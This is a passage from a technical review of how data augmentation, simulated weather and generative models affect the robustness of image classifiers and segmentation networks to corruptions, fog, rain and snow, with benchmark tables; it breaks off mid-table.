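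This is good evidence that resemblance matters, but the 512 schemes are not independent tests. They all combine the same nine operations, so a single helpful operation improves half of them at once. The measure also fails in some conditions that matter outdoors. For AutoAugment, the distance to the fog corruption did not predict the error in fog.

Motion blur shows how resemblance can arise by accident. None of the 512 schemes contains motion blur, and researchers normally consider such a test fair. However, the schemes can overlay several altered copies of a photograph. If the copies are shifted by 0, 1 and 2 pixels and have equal weights, the result is

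⅓ · J(x) + ⅓ · J(x − 1) + ⅓ · J(x − 2)

where J is the original photograph. This is exactly the formula for motion blur with a kernel three pixels long. In a small experiment with one type of operation per network, those trained on pixel-moving operations did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, and those trained on colour operations did no better. Removing the test corruptions from the training program by name therefore doesn't guarantee that the test is new to the network.

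### Corruptions chosen to be unfamiliar

Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, to see how much of the published progress depended on such resemblances. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space, including checkerboards, concentric waves, sparkles and the distortion seen through rippling water. They adjusted the severities so that an ordinary network makes about as many errors on the new benchmark as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation performed.

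The table gives the reduction in ResNet-50's error, in points, compared with ordinary training. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a square patch of the image, and "learned noise" is Rusak and colleagues' method, which uses a second network.

| Training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
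| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| Learned noise | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Style transfer | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

All seven methods helped less on the new corruptions. AugMix and Patch Gaussian did equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept more than half of its gain while Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it. AugMix uses a variety of operations and Patch Gaussian uses one, so the result again favours variety. The gains measured for the three methods with DeepAugment or learned noise are less exact, because they used networks that other researchers had trained with different settings.

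The new corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar are not simply harder than those in ImageNet-C. Five networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation did not do consistently worse on them, and a small vision transformer had a lower error on ImageNet-C-bar (41.1%) than on ImageNet-C (44.5%).

Even the remaining gains may come partly from resemblance to familiar corruptions. AugMix's largest improvement was on a corruption made of scattered dark pixels, which is related to impulse noise even though the two are far apart in feature space. Without that corruption and the checkerboard, error is 57.4% with ordinary training, 57.3% with AutoAugment, 57.2% with Patch Gaussian and 54.3% with AugMix. AugMix therefore still helps with unfamiliar corruptions, but it lowers error by only about three points.

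ImageNet-C-bar tests whether a gain survives on unfamiliar images, but its corruptions include patterns such as concentric waves, which few robots will encounter, so its results can't predict accuracy in sleet or dust. Mintun and colleagues give glare as an example of a condition that a driving system might fail on despite good benchmark scores. They recommend developing a method on one set of corruptions and using a dissimilar set for the final test. For a robot, this could mean developing the augmentation on fog and noise and reserving glare and lens dirt for the test.

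### How many similar images are enough

The same experiments are also encouraging, because only a few of the training images have to resemble a corruption for a network to handle it well. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. The researchers suggest that networks are good at memorising rare examples.

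A second experiment used AugMix's alterations without its consistency term. AugMix produces about five million different alterations in a normal training run. Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000, sorted them by their distance to the test corruptions, and trained networks on subsets of various sizes. About 1,000 random alterations were enough to match normal AugMix. About 100 of the closest ones were enough to beat it, but only by about one point. Using the most dissimilar alterations worsened results by about five points.

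Leaving useful alterations out of training therefore does a lot of harm, but once they are included, showing them more often helps little. This explains why broad augmentation does well. Its many operations can include something similar to many corruptions, and the irrelevant ones do little harm. An engineer who is unsure whether a robot will meet glare, dust or sleet should probably imitate all three, each in a small share of the images, instead of only the most likely one. However, these experiments used simple pictures and synthetic corruptions, and a small share of poor imitations may not be enough.

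### Networks trained on images from the web

Many newer vision networks learn from hundreds of millions of web images, including noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests such networks on anything unfamiliar. A good score may show only that they were trained on the same corruptions.

Li and colleagues searched LAION, a very large public collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures resembling each group of ImageNet-C corruptions. They didn't count these pictures, but if a small share of similar images is enough, as in Mintun and colleagues' experiments, a few foggy pictures in a thousand could matter. Measured by Fréchet inception distance with CLIP features, LAION was closer to ImageNet-C (about 40) than to Li and colleagues' own benchmark (about 70).

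That benchmark, LAION-C, has six distortions designed to be rare even on the web:

- mosaic: other pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the photograph
- glitch: strips of the image shift sideways and the colour channels separate
- vertical lines: short coloured strokes replace the image
- luminance checkerboard: neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker
- geometric shapes: circles, stars and squares cover the image
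- stickers: small patches from other photographs cover it

Each has five levels, from nearly harmless to nearly impossible. The task is again to choose among 16 classes, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Nineteen people did the same task in a laboratory, seeing each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five levels. EVA-G is a large pretrained vision transformer, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose AI models from 2024 that newer versions have replaced.

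| | All six | Mosaic | Glitch | Lines | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
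| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |

In 2018, people were clearly better than networks at recognising objects under unfamiliar distortions. On LAION-C, the best networks are at least as good as the best person on average, and far better when something covers the object or the lighting varies. Large networks also do much better on LAION-C than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone, even though their training data probably didn't include its six corruptions. This weakens the argument that large networks do well on corrupted images only because they were trained on the same corruptions.

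The networks and the people made different mistakes, however. Li and colleagues measured how consistently the two were right or wrong on the same pictures. No network scored much above 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At the highest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object on average, so a correct answer must often come from the background. Relying on the background is useful in a test with 16 classes but risky on the road.

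### What augmentation adds to a large pretrained network

Augmentation helps less when a network has already been pretrained, as in Gao and colleagues' tumour test. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that training on particular corruptions doesn't protect against others, while fine-tuning a large pretrained network (training it further on a smaller dataset) can improve robustness more generally.

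Augmentation can still raise accuracy substantially on distortions that pretraining hasn't prepared a network for. Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer pretrained on two billion LAION images and fine-tuned it on about 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the LAION-C distortions. Accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics, from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 70% to 97% on glitches, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. They wanted to show that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify them, and they trained the network on exactly the distortions in the test. The result therefore supports imitating a known condition but doesn't show that the gain extends to others.

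*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether training on one corruption helps with another. "Adversarial" here refers to ordinary corruptions, not to attacks. The network, ViT-B/16, had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than the standard ImageNet collection but much smaller than LAION. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies on 10,000 images with one of three levels of Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. The copies assigned higher probability to the right answer on the kind of corruption they had trained on. Training on blur neither helped nor harmed performance on noise, the same was true in reverse, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The absence of harm is encouraging after the losses that Yin and colleagues found, but those losses were on fog and contrast, and this experiment tested only blur and noise, which both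 affect fine detail.

Pretraining on web images may leave a network vulnerable to noise. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's accuracy dropped visibly under Gaussian noise from severity 3 and under shot noise from severity 4. These were the only two corruptions that caused a consistent drop across different versions of the network, although the test covered only a few types of object. Blur seems to do less damage. In *Align & Invert* (2025), the features that DINOv2, another large pretrained network, produced for 100 photographs stayed similar after the photographs were blurred or shrunk. Similar features don't guarantee correct answers, but these results suggest that an engineer using a pretrained network with a camera in dim light should try noise augmentation before blur.

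Robots often have to use small networks because their onboard computers are limited, and small networks gain less from web images. On LAION-C, a mid-sized vision transformer pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%, against 57.3% for the large one that Li and colleagues fine-tuned. Another mid-sized transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21k with strong augmentation and regularisation, scored 47.1%. The two mid-sized networks were equally accurate on clean images, but the second also divides the image into smaller patches, 16 pixels wide instead of 32, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

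## Physically simulated weather tested on photographs of real weather

In nearly all the experiments above, researchers wrote the programs that degraded both the training and the test images. Photographs of real weather are a harder test because no experimenter controls how the weather changes the image. Engineers have tried to prepare networks for real weather by simulating how droplets affect light, with mixed results. Simulated fog raised scores on a small set of real photographs but not on a larger one. Simulated rain has helped mainly on road surfaces, when the program also made the road look wet.

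### How ACDC pairs bad weather with clear weather

The larger set is ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded it with a GoPro camera while driving around Switzerland for several days, mostly in towns but also on motorways and country roads. Each recording has only one condition, so the fog recordings are all from daytime and have no rain or snow. "Snow" includes both falling snow and snow on the ground.

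They also drove each bad-weather route in clear daylight, and a program paired the frames by GPS position. The program matched the two whole sequences at once, because taking the nearest clear frame can go wrong where a route loops back on itself. From the recordings they chose 1,000 photographs each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night, at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. Each condition has 400 photographs for training, about 100 for tuning and 500 for testing, and the three groups come from different places. The 19 classes are those of Cityscapes, so a network trained on its clear street scenes can be tested on these photographs without changes.

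The paired photographs show the same place, but the traffic, light and camera position can differ. The camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it in clear weather and at night, so the glass accounts for some of the difference between a clear photograph and its foggy partner.

### Making Foggy Cityscapes

*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* gets the distances for the fog equation from Cityscapes' pairs of photographs, which come from two cameras side by side. The program works in six steps:

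1. It measures how far each point shifts between the two photographs and calculates depth as focal length × camera spacing ÷ shift. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras 0.2 metres apart, a shift of 4 pixels means 100 metres and a shift of 5 means 80, so small errors matter a great deal far away.
2. It discards depths where the two photographs disagree in colour and divides the image into about 2,000 small patches. If at least 60% of a patch has valid depths, the program fits a flat plane to them. Other patches borrow the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour.
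3. It converts depth, which runs straight ahead from the camera, into distance along the line of sight.
4. It calculates the transmission, exp(−βd), for every pixel.
5. It smooths the transmission but keeps sharp edges where the photograph has them, so that the fog behind a car doesn't spill over its outline.
6. It takes the colour of the fog from one pixel, ideally in the sky, and mixes this colour with the clear image according to the transmission.

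Simulated fog looked wrong on sunny scenes because their hard shadows remained visible. The researchers therefore kept only photographs with an overcast sky in which the pixel chosen in step 6 really was sky. Of 3,475 finely labelled photographs, 550 passed, and 498 of these were for training. Each has five foggy versions, with visibility ranging from about 600 metres down to 50. The researchers also added fog to 20,000 other photographs without this check.

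### Results in real fog

The first test set, Foggy Driving, has 101 photographs of real fog, 51 taken with a phone around Zurich and 50 from the web. The researchers took two segmentation networks, Dilation10 and RefineNet, already trained on clear Cityscapes images, and continued training them on images with simulated fog at 300 metres' visibility.

| Network | Further training | mIoU on Foggy Driving |
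|---|---|---|
| Dilation10 | none | 34.9 |
| Dilation10 | 498 foggy images | 37.8 |
| RefineNet | none | 44.3 |
| RefineNet | 498 foggy images | 46.3 |
| RefineNet | 498 foggy images and 20,000 more | 49.7 |

The 20,000 extra images needed no human labels, because a network labelled the clear versions and the same labels were used for the foggy copies. Training with these images gave the largest gain, but some of it may come from the many additional streets rather than the fog.

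The gain for Dilation10 depended on lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) during training. With a constant rate, the score was 34.4, slightly worse than with no fog training. Accurate distances helped, but a cruder version that filled gaps in the depth map with the nearest known value and skipped the smoothing still achieved nearly half of the full gain, scoring 36.2. In object detection on the 33 finely labelled photographs, training with light fog raised AP for cars from 30.5 to 35.3 but left AP for people at 10.3.

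The paper doesn't compare its simulated fog with plain photometric augmentation, such as lowering the contrast of the whole image, or with further training on the same 498 photographs without fog. The second comparison matters because the soft light of an overcast day already resembles fog. The gains therefore don't show that the physics was necessary.

Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, avoided the depth errors by adding fog to 25,000 street scenes rendered entirely by computer. They report better results than earlier methods on photographs of real fog around Zurich, and a further improvement when they combined their images with the earlier ones.

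ACDC's 500 foggy test photographs later provided a larger test. The table gives the mIoU of networks that had no training on ACDC.

| Training | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes (RefineNet) | 46.4 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 29.0 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 45.6 | 51.6 | 41.4 | 29.5 |
| Simulated fog and unlabelled real fog | 51.2 | 53.4 | 47.6 | 32.0 |
| Night-time driving | 50.7 | 54.9 | 48.9 | 32.7 |

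On this test, the network trained on Foggy Cityscapes did slightly worse in fog than the one trained on clear images. The network in the third row used the method from *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Dense Foggy Scene Understanding* (2018), which starts with light simulated fog and moves in stages to photographs of dense real fog. It scored 4.8 points higher than the clear-weather network, so the real photographs probably helped. However, a network adapted to night-time driving did almost as well in fog and better in rain and snow. The networks may differ in more than their training images, but this comparison gives little reason to think that correct fog physics produced the gain.

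The closest thing to a photometric control is FDA, a method that gives clear photographs the broad colours and shading of bad-weather ones without simulating weather. Sakaridis and colleagues tested it with an older network, DeepLabv2, using ACDC's training photographs without their labels. The mIoU rose from 33.5 to 39.5 in fog, from 44.5 to 53.3 in rain and from 40.2 to 46.9 in snow. These gains are larger than those in the table above, but they start from lower scores, and FDA had the advantage of using photographs from the same camera as the test photographs.

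### Rain in the air and rain on the road

Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, simulate rain as a haze with streaks in front of it, extending the renderer from *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019). Most raindrops are too small or too distant to see one by one. In rain of 50 millimetres an hour, only 1.24% of the drops would cover more than a pixel of the camera they modelled. The rest act like thin fog, which reduces the light from the scene to a share

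L = exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

where R is the rainfall in millimetres an hour and d is the distance in kilometres. At 50 millimetres an hour, an object 100 metres away keeps 65% of its light. Even in a storm of 200 millimetres an hour the visibility is about 280 metres, close to the fog setting in the Foggy Driving tests.

For the larger drops, a particle simulator calculates where each one falls during the exposure, given the speed of the car. The renderer picks the most similar streak from a database, stretches it to fit and blurs it if it is out of focus. A drop works like a very wide-angle lens, gathering light from a field of 165 degrees. The renderer estimates that light from the photograph and multiplies the streak's brightness by

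0.94 · F + 0.06 · E

where F is the average light within the drop's field of view, which the drop refracts, and E is the average from all directions, which it reflects. As in real photographs, the streaks show up mainly against dark backgrounds. The renderer leaves out wet roads, reflections and clouds. On a scale from 0 to 1, 67 people gave its pictures an average of 0.44 for realism and real photographs of rain 0.77.

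To test on real rain, Tremblay and colleagues used nuScenes, a large set of driving recordings, and checked its rain labels against weather records. None of the rainy photographs shows falling rain, which the renderer draws as streaks. They show dark, cloudy scenes with out-of-focus drops on the lens, and the renderer does not simulate these drops.

Real rain roughly halved the score of a detector trained on clear photographs, from 32.5 to 16.3 in one set of the paper's figures and from 24.7 to 11.1 in another. The segmentation score fell from 40.8 to 18.7, but this was measured on only 25 hand-labelled photographs each of clear weather and rain. The researchers then trained the models further on 1,000 photographs with simulated rain, increasing it from 25 to 50 to 100 millimetres an hour, because training from scratch with heavy rain had failed. They report better results in real rain and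 in simulated rain, even at 200 millimetres an hour. The abstract gives improvements of 21% for detection, 37% for segmentation and 8% for depth estimation, but doesn't separate real rain from simulated.

Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) simulate rain with water on the ground in *Rain Beyond Streaks*. Their program, CascadeRS, uses existing networks to estimate depth and find the road and pavement. It mirrors the scene above onto the ground and blurs it to make reflections, places irregular puddles, then adds haze and ten layers of rain streaks. They trained the segmentation network SegFormer-B2 on Cityscapes with 9% of the images made rainy, and compared CascadeRS with Cityscapes-Rain, an older set that has only streaks and haze.

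| Training images | ACDC rain, mIoU | Clear Cityscapes, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes only | 42.6 | 68.1 |
| With Cityscapes-Rain | 38.8 | 68.9 |
| With CascadeRS | 42.7 | 66.8 |

Training with streaks and haze made the network almost four points worse in real rain. Adding wet ground removed this loss but gave no average gain. However, when 30% of the training images were rainy, IoU rose by 10.5 points for road and 13.0 for pavement, while rarer classes such as bus and bicycle tended to get worse. A second network, GCNet, improved overall from 35.5 to 39.3, though in a single training run. For object detection, where all the classes are vehicles and people, no mixture of training images gave a consistent gain.

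The comparison has no photometric baseline, but it suggests why older simulations can do harm. By Fréchet inception distance, unaltered dry Cityscapes photographs were closer to ACDC's real rain (117.8) than Cityscapes-Rain was at any strength (145 to 158) or the 2019 renderer was at 40 millimetres an hour (147). Light rain from CascadeRS was closer than the dry photographs, at 99. This distance predicted robustness poorly in the laboratory, but here the simulation that lowered the score was also further from real rain than dry photographs were.

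### Snow that falls and snow that stays

Physical simulators model snow much like rain, as particles in front of the scene. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which von Bernuth and colleagues rebuilt a street in three dimensions and rendered snow or fog into it. The simulated weather harmed object detection about as much as real weather did. This supports using rendered snow as a test, but doesn't show that training on it helps.

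Many engineers use simpler tools, like the augmentation libraries imgaug and albumentations, which imitate precipitation with operations such as added noise. Ruck and colleagues examined both libraries and found that these operations can't reproduce how snow builds up on surfaces.

Results on ACDC suggest that this omission is serious. Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ separately on each of the four conditions and tested it on the same condition. Road and pavement had their lowest scores in snow, which they attribute to snow cover making the two surfaces look alike. Pavement's IoU was 70.9 in snow, compared with 77.4 in both fog and rain. People had their highest score in snow, at 78.2, and their lowest in fog, at 53.5. If falling flakes were the main difficulty, small objects such as people should have scored poorly in snow too. Simulating only the flakes therefore seems to leave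 out the harder part of snow, which is the cover on the ground.

### Other differences that come with the weather

A network may fail in real rain for reasons other than the rain, since rainy drives also have dark skies and different traffic, and may follow other routes. ACDC shows how much such differences could matter, because Sakaridis and colleagues also tested each of the four DeepLabv3+ networks on the conditions it had not trained on.

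| Trained on | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes | 45.7 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 25.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 40.7 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 | 46.0 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 69.3 | 70.5 | 38.0 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 55.6 | 49.6 | 59.2 |

Training on real fog raised the score in fog by 23 points, and training on real rain raised it by 19.5, so most of the gain didn't require foggy photographs. Rain may help partly because it lowers contrast, as fog does. The ACDC photographs also share a camera, a country and a team of annotators, and a network can learn all of these from any of the four conditions. Photographing through a windscreen can't be the whole explanation, because the night photographs were taken without one and training on them still added 12.8 points in fog.

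In the same table, training on 400 labelled photographs of real fog gained 23 points, whereas simulated fog gained between 2.0 and 5.4 points on Foggy Driving and nothing on ACDC. Labelling the real photographs took 3.3 hours each, or about 1,300 hours in total. Training on only 100 labelled ACDC photographs still raised DeepLabv2's score over all four conditions from 38.0 to 47.1. Adding real bad-weather photographs did not lower the score of HRNet, a stronger network, in clear weather. It scored 81.2 on Cityscapes when trained on Cityscapes and ACDC together, and 80.4 when trained on Cityscapes alone.

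Researchers also can't control how severe real weather is, and they often lack measurements of it. ACDC doesn't record visibility in metres, and Tremblay and colleagues knew of no labelled driving set with systematically measured rainfall. For Foggy Driving, researchers inferred that the fog was mostly light or medium because training on fog with 600 or 300 metres of visibility worked better than training on fog with 150. If a network fails on a real set of this kind, researchers can't tell at what visibility it began to fail.

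### FogDrive: the same scenes at three visibilities

*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, July 2026) uses simulated instead of real weather, which gives control over its severity. The dataset consists of 666 scenes of 20 seconds each from CARLA, a driving simulator. Every scene has a clear version and three foggy versions, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The street, traffic and labels are identical in all four. The simulator supplies exact distances, and the fog program is the one Hahner and colleagues developed for rendered scenes.

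Panwar and colleagues trained the detector YOLOv8-m separately on clear images and on each density of fog. They also ran the foggy images through haze-removal programs before giving them to the clear-trained detector. The table shows AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with the best of three haze-removal programs at each density. The clear-trained detector scored 69.2 in clear weather.

| Visibility | Clear-trained | Clear-trained, haze removed | Fog-trained |
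|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 56.1 | 62.7 | 69.3 |
| 100 m | 45.9 | 55.9 | 71.6 |
| 50 m | 27.2 | 43.8 | 64.7 |

The benefit of fog training grew from 13 points in the lightest fog to 37 in the thickest, where the share of vehicles found rose from 25% to 59%. No real dataset could show the effect of severity so clearly. However, the result applies only to simulated fog, because the same program added fog to both the training and test images. Panwar and colleagues advise checking any result on real measurements.

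Some of the scores seem too high for a real camera. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the fog-trained detector scored higher than the clear-trained one did in clear weather. Panwar and colleagues explain that the fog hides background clutter but no labelled vehicles, because all of them are within 100 metres. But a vehicle at 100 metres keeps only 5% of its contrast, and the simulation also fades the noise that would hide such a faint outline in a real photograph. In the thickest fog, a vehicle at that distance keeps 0.25% of its contrast, which reduces a difference of 50 grey levels to about a tenth of one level, yet the vehicle is still labelled. Half of the scenes are at night, when the equation's single fog colour fits poorly. FogDrive has no labelled pedestrians, so it can't show whether fog training helps to detect them.

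A detector that combines cameras and lidar did better in light and moderate fog when trained on a mixture of all three fog densities than when trained on a similar number of scenes with only light or only dense fog. In dense fog, the detector trained only on dense fog did best, scoring 77.6 compared with 75.0 for the mixture.

### Fog chambers

In a fog chamber, experimenters can choose the density of real fog droplets while keeping the scene the same. Tremblay and colleagues mention one such dataset, by Gruber and colleagues, which has detailed depth labels under several kinds of weather produced in a chamber but covers only four scenes. The earlier FOG project built a small chamber with even fog and stable visibility, but its purpose was to test how human drivers react.

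Researchers could use a fog chamber to make the comparison missing from the tests on real fog. They could train one network with the fog equation and another with an equal loss of contrast across the whole image, then test both on photographs of the same objects at 165, 100 and 50 metres of visibility. If the first network did better, and its lead grew with the objects' distance, simulating the physics would be worth the effort. Four scenes are enough to test the optics, but too few to show how either network would perform on an unfamiliar street.

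## Weather images made by generative models

Physical simulators reproduce haze well, but most of the programs described above leave out effects that someone would have to specify by hand, such as how a wet road reflects a shop sign or where snow settles on a parked car. Generative models learn these effects from pictures. A network trained on many photographs of winter streets can repaint a clear street with snow on the roofs and slush in the gutter. However, it can also change everything else in the image, including the objects that the labels describe.

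### How the generators work

An image translation network learns from two collections of photographs, such as clear streets and rainy ones. Most of these networks are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which have two competing parts. The generator alters clear photographs, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the results from real photographs of rain. Training rewards the generator when the discriminator gets it wrong. This competition alone doesn't keep the cars in place, so designers add constraints. CycleGAN, a widely used design, trains one generator G to add rain and another, F, to remove it, and penalises

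‖F(G(x)) − x‖

which is the difference between a photograph x and the version that comes back after both steps. If G erases a car, F has little to rebuild it from, and the penalty rises.

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures. In one common form of training, the program mixes a picture z with random noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t) · z + t · ε

and the network learns which way to change the mixture to get back to the picture. At t = 1 only noise is left, and the network invents a whole picture to suit a text prompt such as "heavy snow". To alter an existing photograph, the program can start from a partly noisy version of it. At t = 0.3 the mixture is still 70% photograph, so the street keeps its layout, but the network may not be able to change enough to bury the pavement. At t = 0.8 it can, but it may also move the cars.

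Extra inputs ease this conflict. The network receives a depth map, an outline drawing or a segmentation map alongside the text, and has been trained on many examples to produce pictures that match the map. An area marked "car" then usually becomes a car of the right shape. If a photograph already has segmentation labels, those can serve as the map. Such maps constrain shape but not appearance, so a red van may come out blue. They also describe the clear scene, so they leave out the snowbanks or puddles that bad weather might add.

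Driving world models are video generators trained on driving footage, often to predict how a drive continues. For weather translation, they take a whole clear-weather video and redraw its frames together, so that a puddle stays in the same place on the road as the car approaches.

### The Bosch pipeline

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, combined a simulator, a diffusion model and a GAN at the engineering company Bosch. Their study is especially useful because it includes both of the comparisons that most others lack, one with ordinary augmentation and one with real photographs of bad weather. The full pipeline works in five steps:

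1. The driving simulator CARLA records a drive in clear weather, then replays it in fog, in rain and at night with every vehicle and pedestrian in the same position.
2. A diffusion model called ALDM paints a more realistic picture from the segmentation map of each simulated frame. It also supplies snow, which CARLA lacks.
3. The program blends each painted picture with the simulated frame.
4. An image translation network, DAUNIT, trains on the resulting pairs of clear and bad-weather images. Real clear photographs replace 10% of the simulated clear ones.
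5. DAUNIT converts ACDC's labelled clear photographs into fog, rain, snow and night scenes, which keep their labels.

The blend in step 3 is

I_B = w · I_D + (1 − w) · I_S

where I_D is the painted picture, I_S is the simulated frame, and the weight w depends on the class of each pixel. It is 0.9 for buildings and vegetation, 0.8 for road, 0.3 for pedestrians and cyclists, and 0.1 for cars. A car in the blended picture is therefore 90% simulator and 10% diffusion model, which limits the diffusion model's influence on the objects it tends to get wrong.

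The pipeline uses no labelled photographs of bad weather, but it matches the colours of its pictures to 20 unlabelled bad-weather frames for each condition, so it uses some information about the test conditions.

The ordinary augmentation is simpler. Its fog effect removes some colour, shifts the rest towards blue and adds 2,000 translucent blobs at random positions, regardless of how far away objects are. Its snow effect overexposes the bright parts of the image and adds scattered flakes.

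### Segmentation and detection scores

For segmentation, Shapiro and colleagues used REIN, which adds small trainable parts to a large pretrained network. They started with a model already trained on Cityscapes and trained it further on ACDC's clear photographs together with one of the sets below. The table gives the mIoU on ACDC's validation photographs, from ten repetitions of each experiment.

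| Added to the clear photographs | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.48 | 78.65 | 76.97 | 57.81 | 78.57 | 75.09 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 83.32 | 79.51 | 77.79 | 60.61 | 78.20 | 75.86 |
| Final synthetic set | 83.35 | 78.98 | 77.85 | 60.48 | 81.72 | 76.48 |
| Real bad weather | 85.53 | 82.35 | 82.54 | 62.12 | 78.82 | 78.27 |

The final synthetic set beat ordinary augmentation by 0.62 points overall, but this lead came from clear weather, where it was 3.52 points ahead. The two differed by less than 0.1 points in fog and snow, and the synthetic set was slightly behind in rain and at night. Averaged over these four conditions, the scores were 74.2 with nothing added, 75.3 with ordinary augmentation, 75.2 with the synthetic set and 78.1 with real photographs.

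This result is worse for the generators than it looks, because the final set combines the ordinary augmentations with two kinds of generated image, one made without the diffusion model and the other without DAUNIT. In the conditions they imitate, the generated images added no measurable improvement over the simple filters. The abstract highlights a relative gain of 4.62% at night, but the filters alone gained 4.8%.

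Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the gain in clear weather comes from the large share of synthetic images in the training set. The network may also have benefited from training on more scenes, since some of those images show simulated streets with their own exact labels. Neither explanation has much to do with weather. Real photographs also add new scenes, with different traffic and objects, so their lead can't be attributed to realism alone.

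The researchers checked the gains over clear photographs with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results, and counted p < 0.1 as significant, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. They report no such test for the difference between the synthetic set and ordinary augmentation. On ACDC's separate test photographs of bad weather, their network scored 78.57, against 77.6 in REIN's published results. That comparison doesn't show whether the synthetic set is better than ordinary augmentation either, because it leaves out ordinary augmentation and earlier work typically trained only on Cityscapes.

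For object detection, they trained EVA-02, another large pretrained network, five times on each set. Each set again included the clear photographs.

| Added to the clear photographs | AP, all conditions | AP, bad weather and night |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 32.51 | 33.27 |
| DAUNIT trained without diffusion | 33.02 | 33.85 |
| DAUNIT trained with ControlNet | 32.26 | 32.83 |
| DAUNIT trained with ALDM | 32.20 | 32.45 |
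| Real bad weather | 36.43 | 39.05 |

The researchers tried ControlNet, which guides a diffusion model with maps, as an alternative to ALDM. Both versions with a diffusion model scored below ordinary augmentation. The best generated set scored half a point higher than ordinary augmentation, while real photographs scored almost four points higher.

Even that half point is uncertain, because Shapiro and colleagues tried 15 combinations of depth, segmentation and object maps as extra inputs to DAUNIT and chose the best version by its score on the same validation photographs. Choosing the highest of many similar scores usually exaggerates the advantage. The scores ranged from 31.90 to 33.02, and only six of the 15 beat ordinary augmentation. Without extra maps, DAUNIT scored 32.45.

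As in the segmentation tests on ACDC, much of the gain in detection didn't depend on training with the same weather as the test. In fog, adding only real fog photographs gave an AP of 44.6, while adding only real rain gave 51.1 and only real snow 51.4. Generated night scenes also helped more in fog than generated fog did (48.4 against 46.5).

### AutoWeather4D, Cosmos and RealWeather

Video methods from 2026 produce much more convincing weather. *AutoWeather4D* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses physical formulas for most of the process and a generative model only for the last step. Several networks first estimate the depth, surface direction, colour and roughness of everything in a driving video. The program then edits these maps to add snow on surfaces that face upwards and puddles that darken the road, make it smoother and ripple where drops land. It then recalculates the light, including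 the glow of each headlamp in fog, which the standard fog equation leaves out. Finally, a video diffusion model starts from a partly noisy version of the result and adds the texture of real footage, guided by the edges in the rendered frames.

To find out whether such videos are useful for training, Liu and colleagues altered driving videos recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo and trained HRDA, a segmentation network, on 6,480 of the resulting frames. They did the same with videos from Cosmos, Nvidia's family of world models. They tested on real photographs from ACDC and from Dark Zurich, a set of night-time street scenes. Mean accuracy in the table is the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over classes.

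| Added training images | ACDC, mean accuracy | Dark Zurich, mIoU | Dark Zurich, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.72 | 23.92 | 38.29 |
| Cosmos | 62.31 | 23.93 | 39.52 |
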